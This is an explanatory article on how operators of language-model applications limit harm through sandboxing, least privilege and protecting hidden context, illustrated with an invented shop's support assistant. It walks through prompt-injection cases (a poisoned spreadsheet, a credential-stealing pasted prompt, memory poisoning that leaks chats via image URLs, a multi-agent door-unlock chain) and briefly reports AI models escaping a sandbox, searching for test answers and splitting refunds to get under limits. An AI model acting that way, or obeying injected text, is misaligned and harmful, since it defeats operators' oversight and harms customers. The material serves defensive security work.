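# Sandboxing Language-Model Applications and Restricting Access to Their System Prompts

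## What a language-model application exposes, and to whom

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. A language-model application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the output to answer people or take actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. The operator is the organisation that builds and runs the application, and is usually separate from both the model's maker and the application's users.

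Operators have two broad ways to limit what an attacker can get out of a language-model application. They can confine the model's actions to a sandbox, in which software outside the model limits the files, processes and network addresses those actions can reach. They can also control what goes into the system prompt and who can read or change it. The system prompt contains the operator's instructions, which the application sends before the user's message and which users do not normally see.

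The running example is an invented online shop whose website has a support assistant. The assistant has five tools, which are functions the application can run when the model calls them. They look up orders, issue refunds, search the shop's help pages, send email, and run code on spreadsheets that customers upload.

### One request, step by step

A customer writes that several mugs arrived broken, attaches a spreadsheet listing them across three orders, and asks for her money back. Before calling the model, the application assembles a text that includes the system prompt, which contains the shop's refund policy and preferred tone. The text also describes the five tools, giving each one's name, what it does and a schema for its inputs. The application adds the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message, and may add help pages that look relevant. Anthropic's *Define tools*, part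 of the developer documentation for the Claude models, explains that the programming interface inserts the tool definitions and the operator's system prompt into a template and sends the result to the model. The customer sees only her messages and the replies, and everything else the model receives is called hidden context.

The model produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its inputs, such as a request to look up order 48213. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. The application's code reads the request, performs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle. The model may then request a spreadsheet total, a refund and a confirmation email, one at a time, before it writes a final answer. A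 model working in such a loop is an agent.

Ordinary code therefore handles the model's request before anything is done, and it can block the request. For example, it can check that order 48213 belongs to the logged-in customer, whatever the model has asked for. The exception is tools that model makers run on their own machines, such as web search and code execution. These have usually finished running by the time the operator's application receives anything. A shop that uses a hosted tool for its spreadsheets is relying on the model maker's sandbox.

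*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the loop as a short algorithm that adds each model output and tool result to a single growing list of messages, only some of which reach the user. The intermediate messages can hold data that nobody meant to show, such as a full order record fetched to answer a question about one mug. They can also hold text that the operator did not write.

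### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Suppose one cell of the customer's spreadsheet contains an instruction for the assistant to refund the three most expensive orders on file. The shop regards the cell as data, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the refund policy and may act on it. This is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A user may type that text, or it may be hidden in content the model reads.

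In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a vulnerable website executes them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes it as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection does.

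Model makers try to supply the missing boundary by wrapping each stretch of text in tags that mark its role (system, user, tool output and so on) and training the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work in several models. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then gave a small open model a conversation in which its own earlier reasoning sat inside user tags. If the model had relied on the tags to identify roles, the classifier should have labelled this reasoning as user text. Instead, the style of the writing overrode the tags, and the classifier on average put the probability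 of "user" at 2% and of "the model's own reasoning" at 85%.

The finding matters because attackers control the style of their text, even though the operator's software controls the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This result is a correlation, but when Ye and colleagues reworded a set of injected texts to remove the imitated style and keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

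Their experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones resist attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is real progress, but "solved" is too strong. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, the result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Repeated attempts also help attackers, and anyone can open a chat with a shop a hundred times. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering account from May 2026, reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, gave way to about 0.1% of single attempts but to 5–6% when the attacker could adapt over 100 tries.

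Researchers differ over whether better training could ever close the gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences built into the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) is more optimistic about future designs that would mark some text as non-executable, but it regards today's delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good practice rather than a hard boundary. Under either view, an operator building an application now can plan for some injected text to get through.

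### The attack surface of a support assistant

An application's attack surface consists of every point through which an attacker can influence it or take something from it. The chat box is the obvious one for the shop. The tools add more, because each can bring in untrusted content (any text or file that someone other than the operator could have written), carry out an action, or both. David C's rule for judging the actions is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tool.

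| Tool | Untrusted content it can bring in | Worst use by someone steering the model |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders | Delivery notes and gift messages typed by customers | Reading other customers' names, addresses and purchases |
| Issue refunds | Almost none | Paying out on every order the tool will accept |
| Search help pages | Text by anyone who can edit or comment on a page | Little directly, but a planted page reaches every customer who asks about its subject |
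| Send email | None, unless replies come back to the assistant | Sending stolen data out, or defrauding customers in the shop's name |
| Run code on spreadsheets | Any cell, comment or sheet name in the file | Reading every file, password and network address within reach of the machine that runs the code |

The exposures in the table's rows combine. A poisoned spreadsheet can do little harm in an assistant that only adds up columns, but it can do a lot in one that can also look up orders and send email.

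Besides injecting text, attackers can exploit ordinary bugs in the software around the model or publish add-ons that are malicious from the start. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that users extend with third-party add-ons called skills, had more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities within about six months of its release in November 2025. They also cite the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

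### Who or what causes the harm, and how much of it

Anthropic groups the risks of its own agents into user misuse, misbehaviour by the model and outside attacks. Users may misuse an agent through malice or carelessness, as when a customer claims a refund for mugs that arrived intact. A model misbehaves when it takes a harmful action that no one asked for. The shop's assistant might refund the same order twice, or split a large refund into small ones to get under a limit. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It notes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Outside attackers work through files, tools, web pages or the network.

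The categories overlap. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague what looked like a routine request, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researcher had buried an instruction in the prompt to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had unknowingly supplied the instruction himself. A fraudster could try the same on the shop's customers by promising a voucher to anyone who pastes a certain message into the support chat.

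Because causes are hard to tell apart at the moment of action, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that the system should block a prohibited action whether an attacker, a model error or a misaligned objective produced it. This goal shifts attention from how likely a failure is to its blast radius, the most damage that can follow if a component is compromised or misbehaves. Anthropic reports that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, while each new capability and permission increases the blast radius. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

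Suppose the shop's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a year and one in 10,000 ends in a refund that it should not have issued. If the application's code caps refunds at £50 per conversation, those ten conversations lose the shop at most £500 a year. Without a cap, any one of them could refund every order the tool can reach. Halving the model's failure rate would not reduce that maximum loss.

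### What each of the two measures limits

A sandbox limits the damage a model can do by restricting its actions. The limits hold even when deceptive input misleads the model, because the software enforcing them does not follow instructions in the model's text. A sandbox does not prevent harm from permitted actions. For example, sandboxing the spreadsheet code will not stop a mistaken refund.

Restricting access to the system prompt and the rest of the hidden context limits what an attacker can learn or alter. Learning the shop's rules helps an attacker plan a more targeted attack. Altering them is worse, because the model gives the operator's text more weight than a customer's and the change can last. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT desktop app in which a malicious web page or document planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on,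 the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server in the URL of an invisible image. Preventing web content from writing to memory or limiting which servers the app could contact would have stopped the leak.

An instruction such as "Never refund more than £50" is worth including in a system prompt, and a model will mostly follow it, but it neither sandboxes the application nor restricts access to the prompt. Anthropic classes system prompts with the measures that shape what an agent tends to do without changing what it can do.

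### Where the OWASP list ranks these risks

In August, OWASP (2026), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a ranking that many security teams use to set priorities. Prompt injection stayed first, and Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third. Excessive Agency is damage that results from giving a model more than its job requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists its causes as too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The shop would have all three if its email tool could also delete messages, its order lookup covered every customer, and large refunds went out without a staff check.

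Earlier editions relied on expert judgement alone. For this edition, ReversingLabs reported from an interview with project co-founder Steve Wilson, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, so that a single noisy year could not overturn the consensus. The two sources agreed on Excessive Agency but differed widely on prompt injection, which would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the experts were overrating the risk, or if databases filed injection attacks under the damage they caused. The third place for Excessive Agency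 therefore has firmer evidence than the first place for prompt injection.

Hidden Context Exposure is eighth on OWASP's 2026 list. The 2025 edition ranked it seventh and called it System Prompt Leakage, a name that Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the guide, says suggested too narrow a problem. The new entry also covers tool schemas, developer instructions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the model's input that users do not see, and OWASP advises operators to assume that attackers can discover all of it. OWASP treats exposure mainly as a way to make other attacks more effective, and rates its severity from merely informative to critical. The shop's system prompt might contain nothing more sensitive than a tone of voice, while the description of its refund tool mentions that claims under £40 go through without review. A fraudster who extracted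 that description would know to keep each claim below £40.

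## Deciding what data and which tools to wall off

The fraudster would gain little from knowing the £40 threshold if the refund tool itself limited how much one customer could claim. To find gaps like this, an operator lists everything the model can reach and decides whether to remove each item, narrow it or require approval for its use. The goal is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its current task needs. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, trace this principle to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder on protecting information in computer systems.

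### Making the inventory

The inventory covers tools, data stores, credentials (the passwords, keys and accounts the application uses) and outgoing channels. Outgoing channels are easy to miss. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that data can leave when an application calls a web service, loads an image or shows a link that the user can click. The shop's chat window is therefore an outgoing channel if it displays images from any web address.

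For each entry, the operator records who needs it, whether it reads or writes, whether anyone can undo the effect, and whose data it touches. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, also calls for recording a named owner and the worst outcome the agent can complete before an independent decision is required. For the refund tool, that outcome is the largest sum the agent can refund without a staff check.

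Two research groups have published labels that an operator could reuse. Iyer and Babu sort tools into three tiers. Low-risk tools only read, medium-risk tools make changes that someone can reverse, and high-risk tools do something irreversible, visible to outsiders or involving money. When in doubt, they choose the higher tier, since that only adds an approval step. The shop's order lookup only reads, but putting it in the lowest tier would be a mistake because, as OpenAI notes, nobody can reliably undo a disclosure. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by labelling the privacy of a tool's output separately from the tool's action. They also label whether the output comes from a trusted source.

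The shop's inventory might look like this:

| Entry | Who needs it | Reads or writes | Can anyone undo it? | Whose data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Customers asking about an order | Reads | Not after a leak | Every customer's | Narrow to the logged-in customer |
| Refunds | Customers with a valid claim | Writes | Rarely | The customer's and the shop's | Narrow the amount, gate anything larger |
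| Help-page search | Everyone | Reads | Nothing to undo | Nobody's | Keep, but limit who can edit the pages |
| Email | Nobody, if other code sends confirmations | Sends | No | Any recipient's | Remove |
| Code on spreadsheets | Customers with bulk claims | Runs code | Yes, in a disposable workspace | The uploader's | Narrow with a sandbox |
| Database password | The lookup tool | Reads and writes | Only from backups | Every customer's | Replace with a read-only account |
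| Memory of past chats | Returning customers | Reads and writes | Yes, by deleting entries | Every customer's | Separate by customer |
| Images and links in replies | Few customers | Sends | No | Whoever the chat concerns | Remove outside images, allow links to the shop only |

Removing an entry is the most reliable choice, because nobody has to predict how an attacker might use it. The shop can remove the email tool and still confirm refunds. Once a refund goes through, ordinary code sends a fixed message to the address on the customer's account, so the model controls neither the recipient nor the wording.

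Narrowing access often means replacing a general tool with a specific one. A tool that can only fetch one order by number is safer than one that runs any database query the model writes, because the second can do anything its database account allows. In their survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that safe tool use depends less on the model working out the right behaviour than on interfaces that specify what a tool can do and how far to trust it.

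The inventory also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a connector that can only read today. It advises keeping new actions switched off until the tool's owner has reviewed them, and recommends testing tools both individually and in combination.

### The confused deputy

Suppose a customer asks the assistant for the delivery address on someone else's order. The model calls the lookup tool, which returns the address because the assistant's account can read every order in the database. When someone who lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act on their behalf, security researchers call this the confused-deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Ji and colleagues describe an Android app that had no permission to read the phone's location but obtained it through the settings app.

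The attack also worked on a system of several cooperating agents. A user installs a third-party web-search agent whose hidden system prompt includes an instruction to have the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but it broadcasts the request to the other agents, and the smart-lock agent opens the door. Instructions hidden in a web page can trigger the same sequence when a benign search agent reads them.

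The remedy is to check the permissions of the person asking. When the customer logs in, the application stores her customer number on the server, outside the conversation. The lookup tool, as described to the model, takes only an order number. When the model requests an order, the application's code adds the stored customer number, and the query returns a record only if both numbers match. A request for order 51977 then returns no record, even if the customer persuaded the model to make it.

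An instruction in the system prompt cannot replace this check, because anyone can claim to be the account holder's husband. Letting the model fill in the customer number would be no better, since an attacker could prompt it to supply a different one. OpenAI advises enforcing authorisation at the affected resource, separately from the credential that lets an agent connect to it. The shop's database should therefore apply the same rule, so that a bug in the lookup tool does not expose everyone's orders again.

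Even when an application has verified who is making a request, an attacker may have supplied part of the input. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a design that fixes the sequence of tool calls before the model reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked it to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that substituted his own ID, so the system gave the attacker access, even though the request came from the real owner and used the right tool. A spreadsheet could redirect a refund in the same way by naming a bank account. The shop can prevent this with a refund tool that accepts no destination and pays only to the card used for the original purchase.

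### Filtering retrieval and memory by user

Many applications search a store of documents or past conversations and add the best matches to the model's input, a step called retrieval. The application has to filter out anything the user isn't allowed to see before this text reaches the model. If the shop retrieves other customers' complaints and instructs the assistant not to mention them, those customers' privacy depends on the model following that instruction. It is safer to attach a customer number to every private record and search only the public help pages and records with the logged-in customer's number.

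Mixing users in one conversation also lets one user give instructions with another's authority. Ji and colleagues combined a homeowner's request to read messages left by guests with a guest's instruction to open the front door. The attack remained practical against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist injection. Their system, SEAgent, keeps a separate history for each user.

Injected text can also stay in memory and take effect later. A search result might contain an instruction to share the user's location at the next request. If the application keeps the text but not the fact that it came from a web search, the later action looks like something the user requested. SEAgent therefore stores each memory item with its origin and restores that origin whenever it reuses the item.

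Per-customer filters don't block a poisoned help page, because all customers share the help pages. The inventory therefore limits who can edit them.

### Limits enforced in code

The table below compares the assistant before and after these changes. All the figures are invented, and the shop now trades in euros.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the lookup tool can read | 400,000 | The logged-in customer's own 12 |
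| What the lookup tool's database account can do | Read and change every table | Read the order details that customers ask about |
| The €200 refund limit | A sentence in the system prompt | A check in the refund tool, per customer per month |
| Most that one hijacked conversation can refund | €24 million (400,000 orders averaging €60) | €200 |
| Most that all conversations can refund in a day | No limit | €5,000, after which staff approve each refund |

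The first change cuts the number of readable orders by a factor of more than 33,000, and the customer never needed the others. With the read-only account, an attacker who finds a flaw in the lookup tool still cannot alter an order or mark it as unpaid. The refund tool needs its own account, because an account shared by both tools would need write permission.

Under the refund limit, a customer with €350 of broken mugs has to wait for a member of staff. The limit has to apply to a running total, because a limit on each call would let the model issue €5,000 as 25 refunds of €200. The tool must keep that total outside the conversation, where neither a new chat nor a persuasive message can reset it. The daily limit caps losses from attacks that reach many customers at once. Without it, a poisoned help page that triggered the maximum refund for 500 customers would cost the shop €100,000, even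 though the money went to the customers' own cards and the attacker gained nothing.

A limit enforced in code caps the loss but doesn't ensure that each payment is correct. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier is approved and the price is under the limit, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody authorised. A €150 refund for mugs that arrived intact also passes every check in the table. Requiring a person to approve new kinds of commitment would stop the renewal, but the shop would probably accept some small false claims to keep refunds quick.

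### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules help an operator spot dangerous combinations in the inventory. The first is the lethal trifecta, which Willison published in June 2025. According to Willison, an attacker can steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content that tells the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three blocks this attack.

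Willison had collected dozens of examples, from products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In one, a single connector for the code-hosting site GitHub supplied all three ingredients. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, access private code, and publish changes that contained what it had read. Vendors usually fixed such flaws by closing the outgoing channel, which is often the easiest of the three to give up. The shop does the same when it removes the email tool and blocks outside images. Its code runner also needs network limits, or a spreadsheet could still cause it to send data out.

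Willison rejects the alternative of relying on filters to detect attacks. Vendors advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade when attackers can keep trying. His series *Prompt injection* (2025) describes later evidence that supports him, an October 2025 study in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

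The main weakness of the trifecta, as Willison acknowledges, is that it covers only data theft. For example, an injected instruction to refund the three most expensive orders can harm a shop without any private data leaving it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third element to cover this. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

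- it processes untrustworthy input (A);
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B);
- it changes state or communicates externally (C).

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta drew on the trifecta and on a 2019 rule for the Chromium browser that lets programmers combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (quoted in Willison's *Chromium Docs*, 2025).

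Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant may read the web and hold a customer's details if a person confirms every booking (A and B). A research agent may browse freely if it runs in a sandbox with no login sessions or private data (A and C). An internal coding agent may change production systems if it reads only material from trusted authors (B and C). An agent can also switch pairs during a session, for example by browsing first and then losing the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files.

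The shop's assistant has all three properties. To comply, the shop could have staff approve every refund, refuse attachments and other outside text in chats where the assistant can issue refunds, or process spreadsheets in a separate session that has no access to orders. A €200 limit in code would not satisfy the rule, because the rule applies equally to a €20 refund and a €20,000 one. This is a drawback for businesses that can afford small losses but can't afford to have a person check every action.

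Willison also objected that Meta's original diagram marked every pair as "safe", although an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter. Meta also relabelled the pairs "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but the operator must still decide which systems are sensitive, and that is the hardest judgement. The rule therefore works best after the inventory and cannot replace it.

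Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It does not address excessive permissions or an agent's own mistakes, so an agent that reads only trusted text can still delete the wrong database. The rule can also fail when users approve warnings without reading them.

### Granting tools only when a task needs them

The measures described so far set an assistant's permissions before the conversation starts. Three systems from 2026 adjust an agent's permissions during the task. Iyer and Babu built a filter called risk-aware causal gating, and Ji and colleagues built SEAgent. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduced PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents. All three systems reduced harmful actions to zero in their main security tests, but they also reduced the amount of work completed, to different degrees.

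| System | Harmful actions without it | With it | Task success without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-aware causal gating (Iyer and Babu, June 2026) | 100% of injections with all tools visible, 25% with only the next useful tools visible | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| PORTICO (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) | Violations in 82% of runs with a fixed allowlist, 86% with a coarse sandbox | 0% | 97% | 87% |
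| SEAgent (Ji and colleagues, January 2026) | 39% of injections | 0% | 73% of tool calls correct | 68% |

A causal gating filter hides a dangerous tool until the task needs it and someone has authorised it. Each tool has a description of what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which facts must be on record before the model may use it. At every step, the filter finds the route from the current state to the goal with the lowest score, which is the number of steps plus λ times the total risk. Low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. With λ set to 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the filter chooses a safe route even if it is seven steps longer. It then shows the model only the next tools on that route, and withholds any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorisation is missing. If no tools remain, it offers one that can obtain the authorisation, such as a confirmation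 step, or stops and requests human intervention.

Iyer and Babu tested this on RiskGate, their own benchmark of 100 simulated tools. The attacks covered 80 tasks in which a dangerous tool looked useful too early, with three injected instructions for each task. The agent was a simple program that obeyed every injection if it could see the tool. Its 0% result confirms that the filter worked as designed, since no agent can call a tool that the application will not run. The 25% for filtering by usefulness alone reflects the 20 tasks out of 80 that the researchers built with a dangerous shortcut. Seven commercial and open models later produced the same 25% and 0%, probably because the test software made them choose a tool wherever possible.

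The protection depends on who can record an authorisation. When the researchers let injected text record one, the attack success rate returned to 25%. Their benchmark is also lenient, because opening an email can count as approval to delete it. A shop should require something stronger before a refund, such as a confirmation button that the customer presses outside the chat. Even then, the filter does not check the inputs to an available tool.

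PORTICO addresses the problem of agents keeping permissions they no longer need. A written contract for each task lists the files an agent may use from the start, the extra ones it may request, those it may never touch, and the events that end each extra permission. When the agent requests an extra file, the monitor checks the contract and issues a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file and purpose. The monitor cancels the handle after a trusted event, such as the tests passing, but not merely because the agent says it has finished.

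The 82% and 86% violation rates come from 17 scenarios that placed tempting but irrelevant files within reach of Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open coding model. They show why a fixed list or a sandbox around the whole project is not enough, because both allow access to files that the current task does not need. PORTICO's violation rate of zero is less informative, because the contract that set its rules also defined what counted as a violation. On 37 other tasks, PORTICO completed 87% of runs, against 97% for the fixed list. Without temporary permissions it completed only 21%, so strict least privilege is hardly usable if an agent cannot ask for more access.

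The best evidence for revoking access comes from comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them. Both versions finished all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reuse an expired permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. Revocation can also interrupt legitimate work. In trials on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write, which could determine whether a small operator can use the method.

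SEAgent applies mandatory access control, in which a central policy decides what programs may do, regardless of what they request. It records how information moves between users, agents, tools and document stores, and checks each new tool call against its rules. One rule blocks a sensitive action if unverified outside content has flowed into the agent. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to zero.

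Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so their results do not show how much the protection reduces usefulness on the tasks used to test it against attacks. That gap matters because a rule could stop every attack by blocking every sensitive action. In the shop example, the customer with the broken mugs uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a refund. If the shop labels uploads as unverified, the rule blocks the refund. SEAgent can ask the user for approval instead, but the customer would then be approving her own refund, so the shop would have to send the question to staff.

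Labels need to be chosen carefully. SEAgent's two false alarms in the single-request version of API-Bank both followed a Wikipedia search, and the researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also let an attacker's text through. SEAgent also permits any action that no rule covers, while PORTICO and causal gating refuse any action they cannot justify. If the shop added a tool and forgot to write a rule for it, SEAgent would leave the tool open and nobody might notice. The other two systems would block the tool, so someone would discover the omission when they first tried to use it.

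## Choosing and building the sandbox for code and files

Of the shop's tools, the spreadsheet tool is the hardest to restrict with ordinary checks. The refund tool can compare one sum with a limit, but the spreadsheet tool runs whatever program the model writes, and nobody can list in advance everything such a program might do. The shop therefore has to limit what the program can access while it runs.

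### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, memory, devices and network connections. To open a file, a program makes a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the untrusted code can reach. A flaw in any part it can reach may let the code escape the sandbox.

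A process sandbox runs code directly on the host's kernel but restricts what the code can do. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt framework enforces a written profile of what a process may do. On Linux, developers combine several tools. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system and of the running processes. Seccomp makes the kernel reject system calls that a filter forbids. Landlock restricts access to folders and network ports, and a program can apply it without administrator rights. The limits then last for the life of the process, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an article about a sandboxing tool that uses Landlock.

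A container, such as those Docker runs, packages a program with its own files and libraries and gives it a separate view of processes and network connections. It still uses the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, notes that a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the machine.

gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the code and the host. This program, the Sentry, intercepts every system call. As Docker explains, the Sentry handles the call with its own versions of Linux's networking, file system and memory management. It makes a tightly filtered call to the host only when it has to, for example to read from a disk.

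A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, simulates the hardware and separates the guest from the host with help from the processor. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. MicroVMs such as Firecracker simulate only a few devices, which leaves less to attack and shortens start-up time. According to *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a microVM sandbox for Macs, Amazon runs its Lambda and Fargate services on Firecracker.

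| Isolation | Strength | Start-up | Compatibility | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Shares the host's kernel, so it depends on the policy and on the kernel having no usable flaw | 6–30 ms | Runs the tools already installed, with exceptions such as Docker | Many short commands on a developer's own machine |
| Container | Shares the host's kernel, weaker than a microVM | About 300 ms | Runs most Linux software, but someone must maintain the package of files | Fairly trusted code that needs a repeatable set-up |
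| gVisor | Own kernel in software, with a small filtered link to the host's | About 200 ms | Some build tools rely on system-call details that gVisor handles differently | Server-side code from many users |
| MicroVM | Own kernel behind a hardware boundary | About 100 ms | Runs most Linux software, if the host supports hardware virtualisation | Code or files from strangers |
| Full virtual machine | Own kernel behind a hardware boundary, with more simulated devices | A full system boot | Runs almost anything, including other operating systems | Desktop agents whose users cannot judge commands |

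The times come from Wang and Zheng's *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on their own process sandbox, which is the 6 ms entry. They had an interest in showing that the alternatives are slow, but even in their figures a microVM is faster than a Docker container. *Tracekit Box* gives Firecracker's boot time as the low hundreds of milliseconds. Either delay matters to a coding agent that runs dozens of commands a minute, but matters little to a customer waiting for one total.

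The best measurements of sandbox strength come from *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026). They installed five products on one server with default settings and ran the same tests on each. They counted the different system calls that reached the host while a short Python data-analysis script ran, and the facts about the host that code inside the sandbox could discover. They also checked for 14 system features that attackers had used to escape or gain extra privileges.

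| Product | Isolation | Kinds of system call reaching the host | Host details leaked (of 28) | Risky features within reach (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 1 | 12 |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 0 | 11 |
| gVisor | Kernel in software | 41 | 2 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 10 | 11 |

The technologies rank as expected on the first two measures. The container revealed the host's processor, memory, kernel version and even the serial numbers of its disks. It did poorly partly because Daytona runs containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual protections.

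The last column is harder to interpret because, in a microVM, many of these features belong to the guest's own kernel, so an attacker who exploits one is still inside the virtual machine. But Arrakis scored worst partly because its default image gave ordinary programs access to the processor's virtualisation features, which they did not need. Updates varied just as much. Arrakis had not changed its hypervisor version since February 2025, and the default version for self-hosted E2B was 399 days old. An operator who picks the strongest technology can still get a badly configured or outdated version of it.

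The comparison did not include process sandboxes, and nobody has settled how they rank against containers. *SideKernel* points out that Seatbelt shares the kernel, as a container does, but also enforces a policy inside it, so the ranking depends on the attack. Virtual machines can also fail. Slides by richargh cite an August 2026 test by the security firm Trail of Bits in which agents escaped a conventional virtual machine three times, but not a Firecracker microVM.

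Strong isolation from the host also doesn't stop data from leaving over a permitted connection. For Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026), Eitan Geiger set up three copies of a coding agent: one in a lightweight virtual machine, one in OpenShell (NVIDIA's process sandbox with a network filter), and one in OpenShell inside a virtual machine. He ran two attacks directly, without waiting for a model to be tricked into running them. Only the combined setup stopped both. The virtual machine alone stopped an attack on a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017, but it let the agent's passwords and settings out to a test server. OpenShell alone blocked the leak, but the kernel attack altered data visible to another container.

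Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product and chose the two attacks to make this point, so the test doesn't measure how often either attack would occur. But it shows why a process sandbox cannot make up for a flawed kernel. OpenShell's enforcement software runs on the same kernel as the code it restricts, so an attacker who controls that kernel could alter the enforcement.

### One command, from request to result

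Suppose a developer at the shop asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the program that totals spreadsheets, and the model requests a test run. Codex first checks the policy. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a read-only mode, a default mode that permits edits and routine commands inside the project folder, and a full-access mode with no restrictions. Developers can also write more specific rules. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes the project folder writable but blocks all access to files ending in ".env", where programmers often keep passwords.

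On Linux, Codex then starts the command through bubblewrap. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) shows that bubblewrap first presents the whole file system as read-only, then makes the project folder writable, and finally makes the folder's version history read-only again. The order matters because each step overrides the previous one for its part of the file system. The command also gets a separate list of processes, so it cannot interfere with other programs on the machine.

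These restrictions have to be in place before any untrusted code runs. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock, for example, holds each new process until its limits are active and the supervising program is ready, then loads the command.

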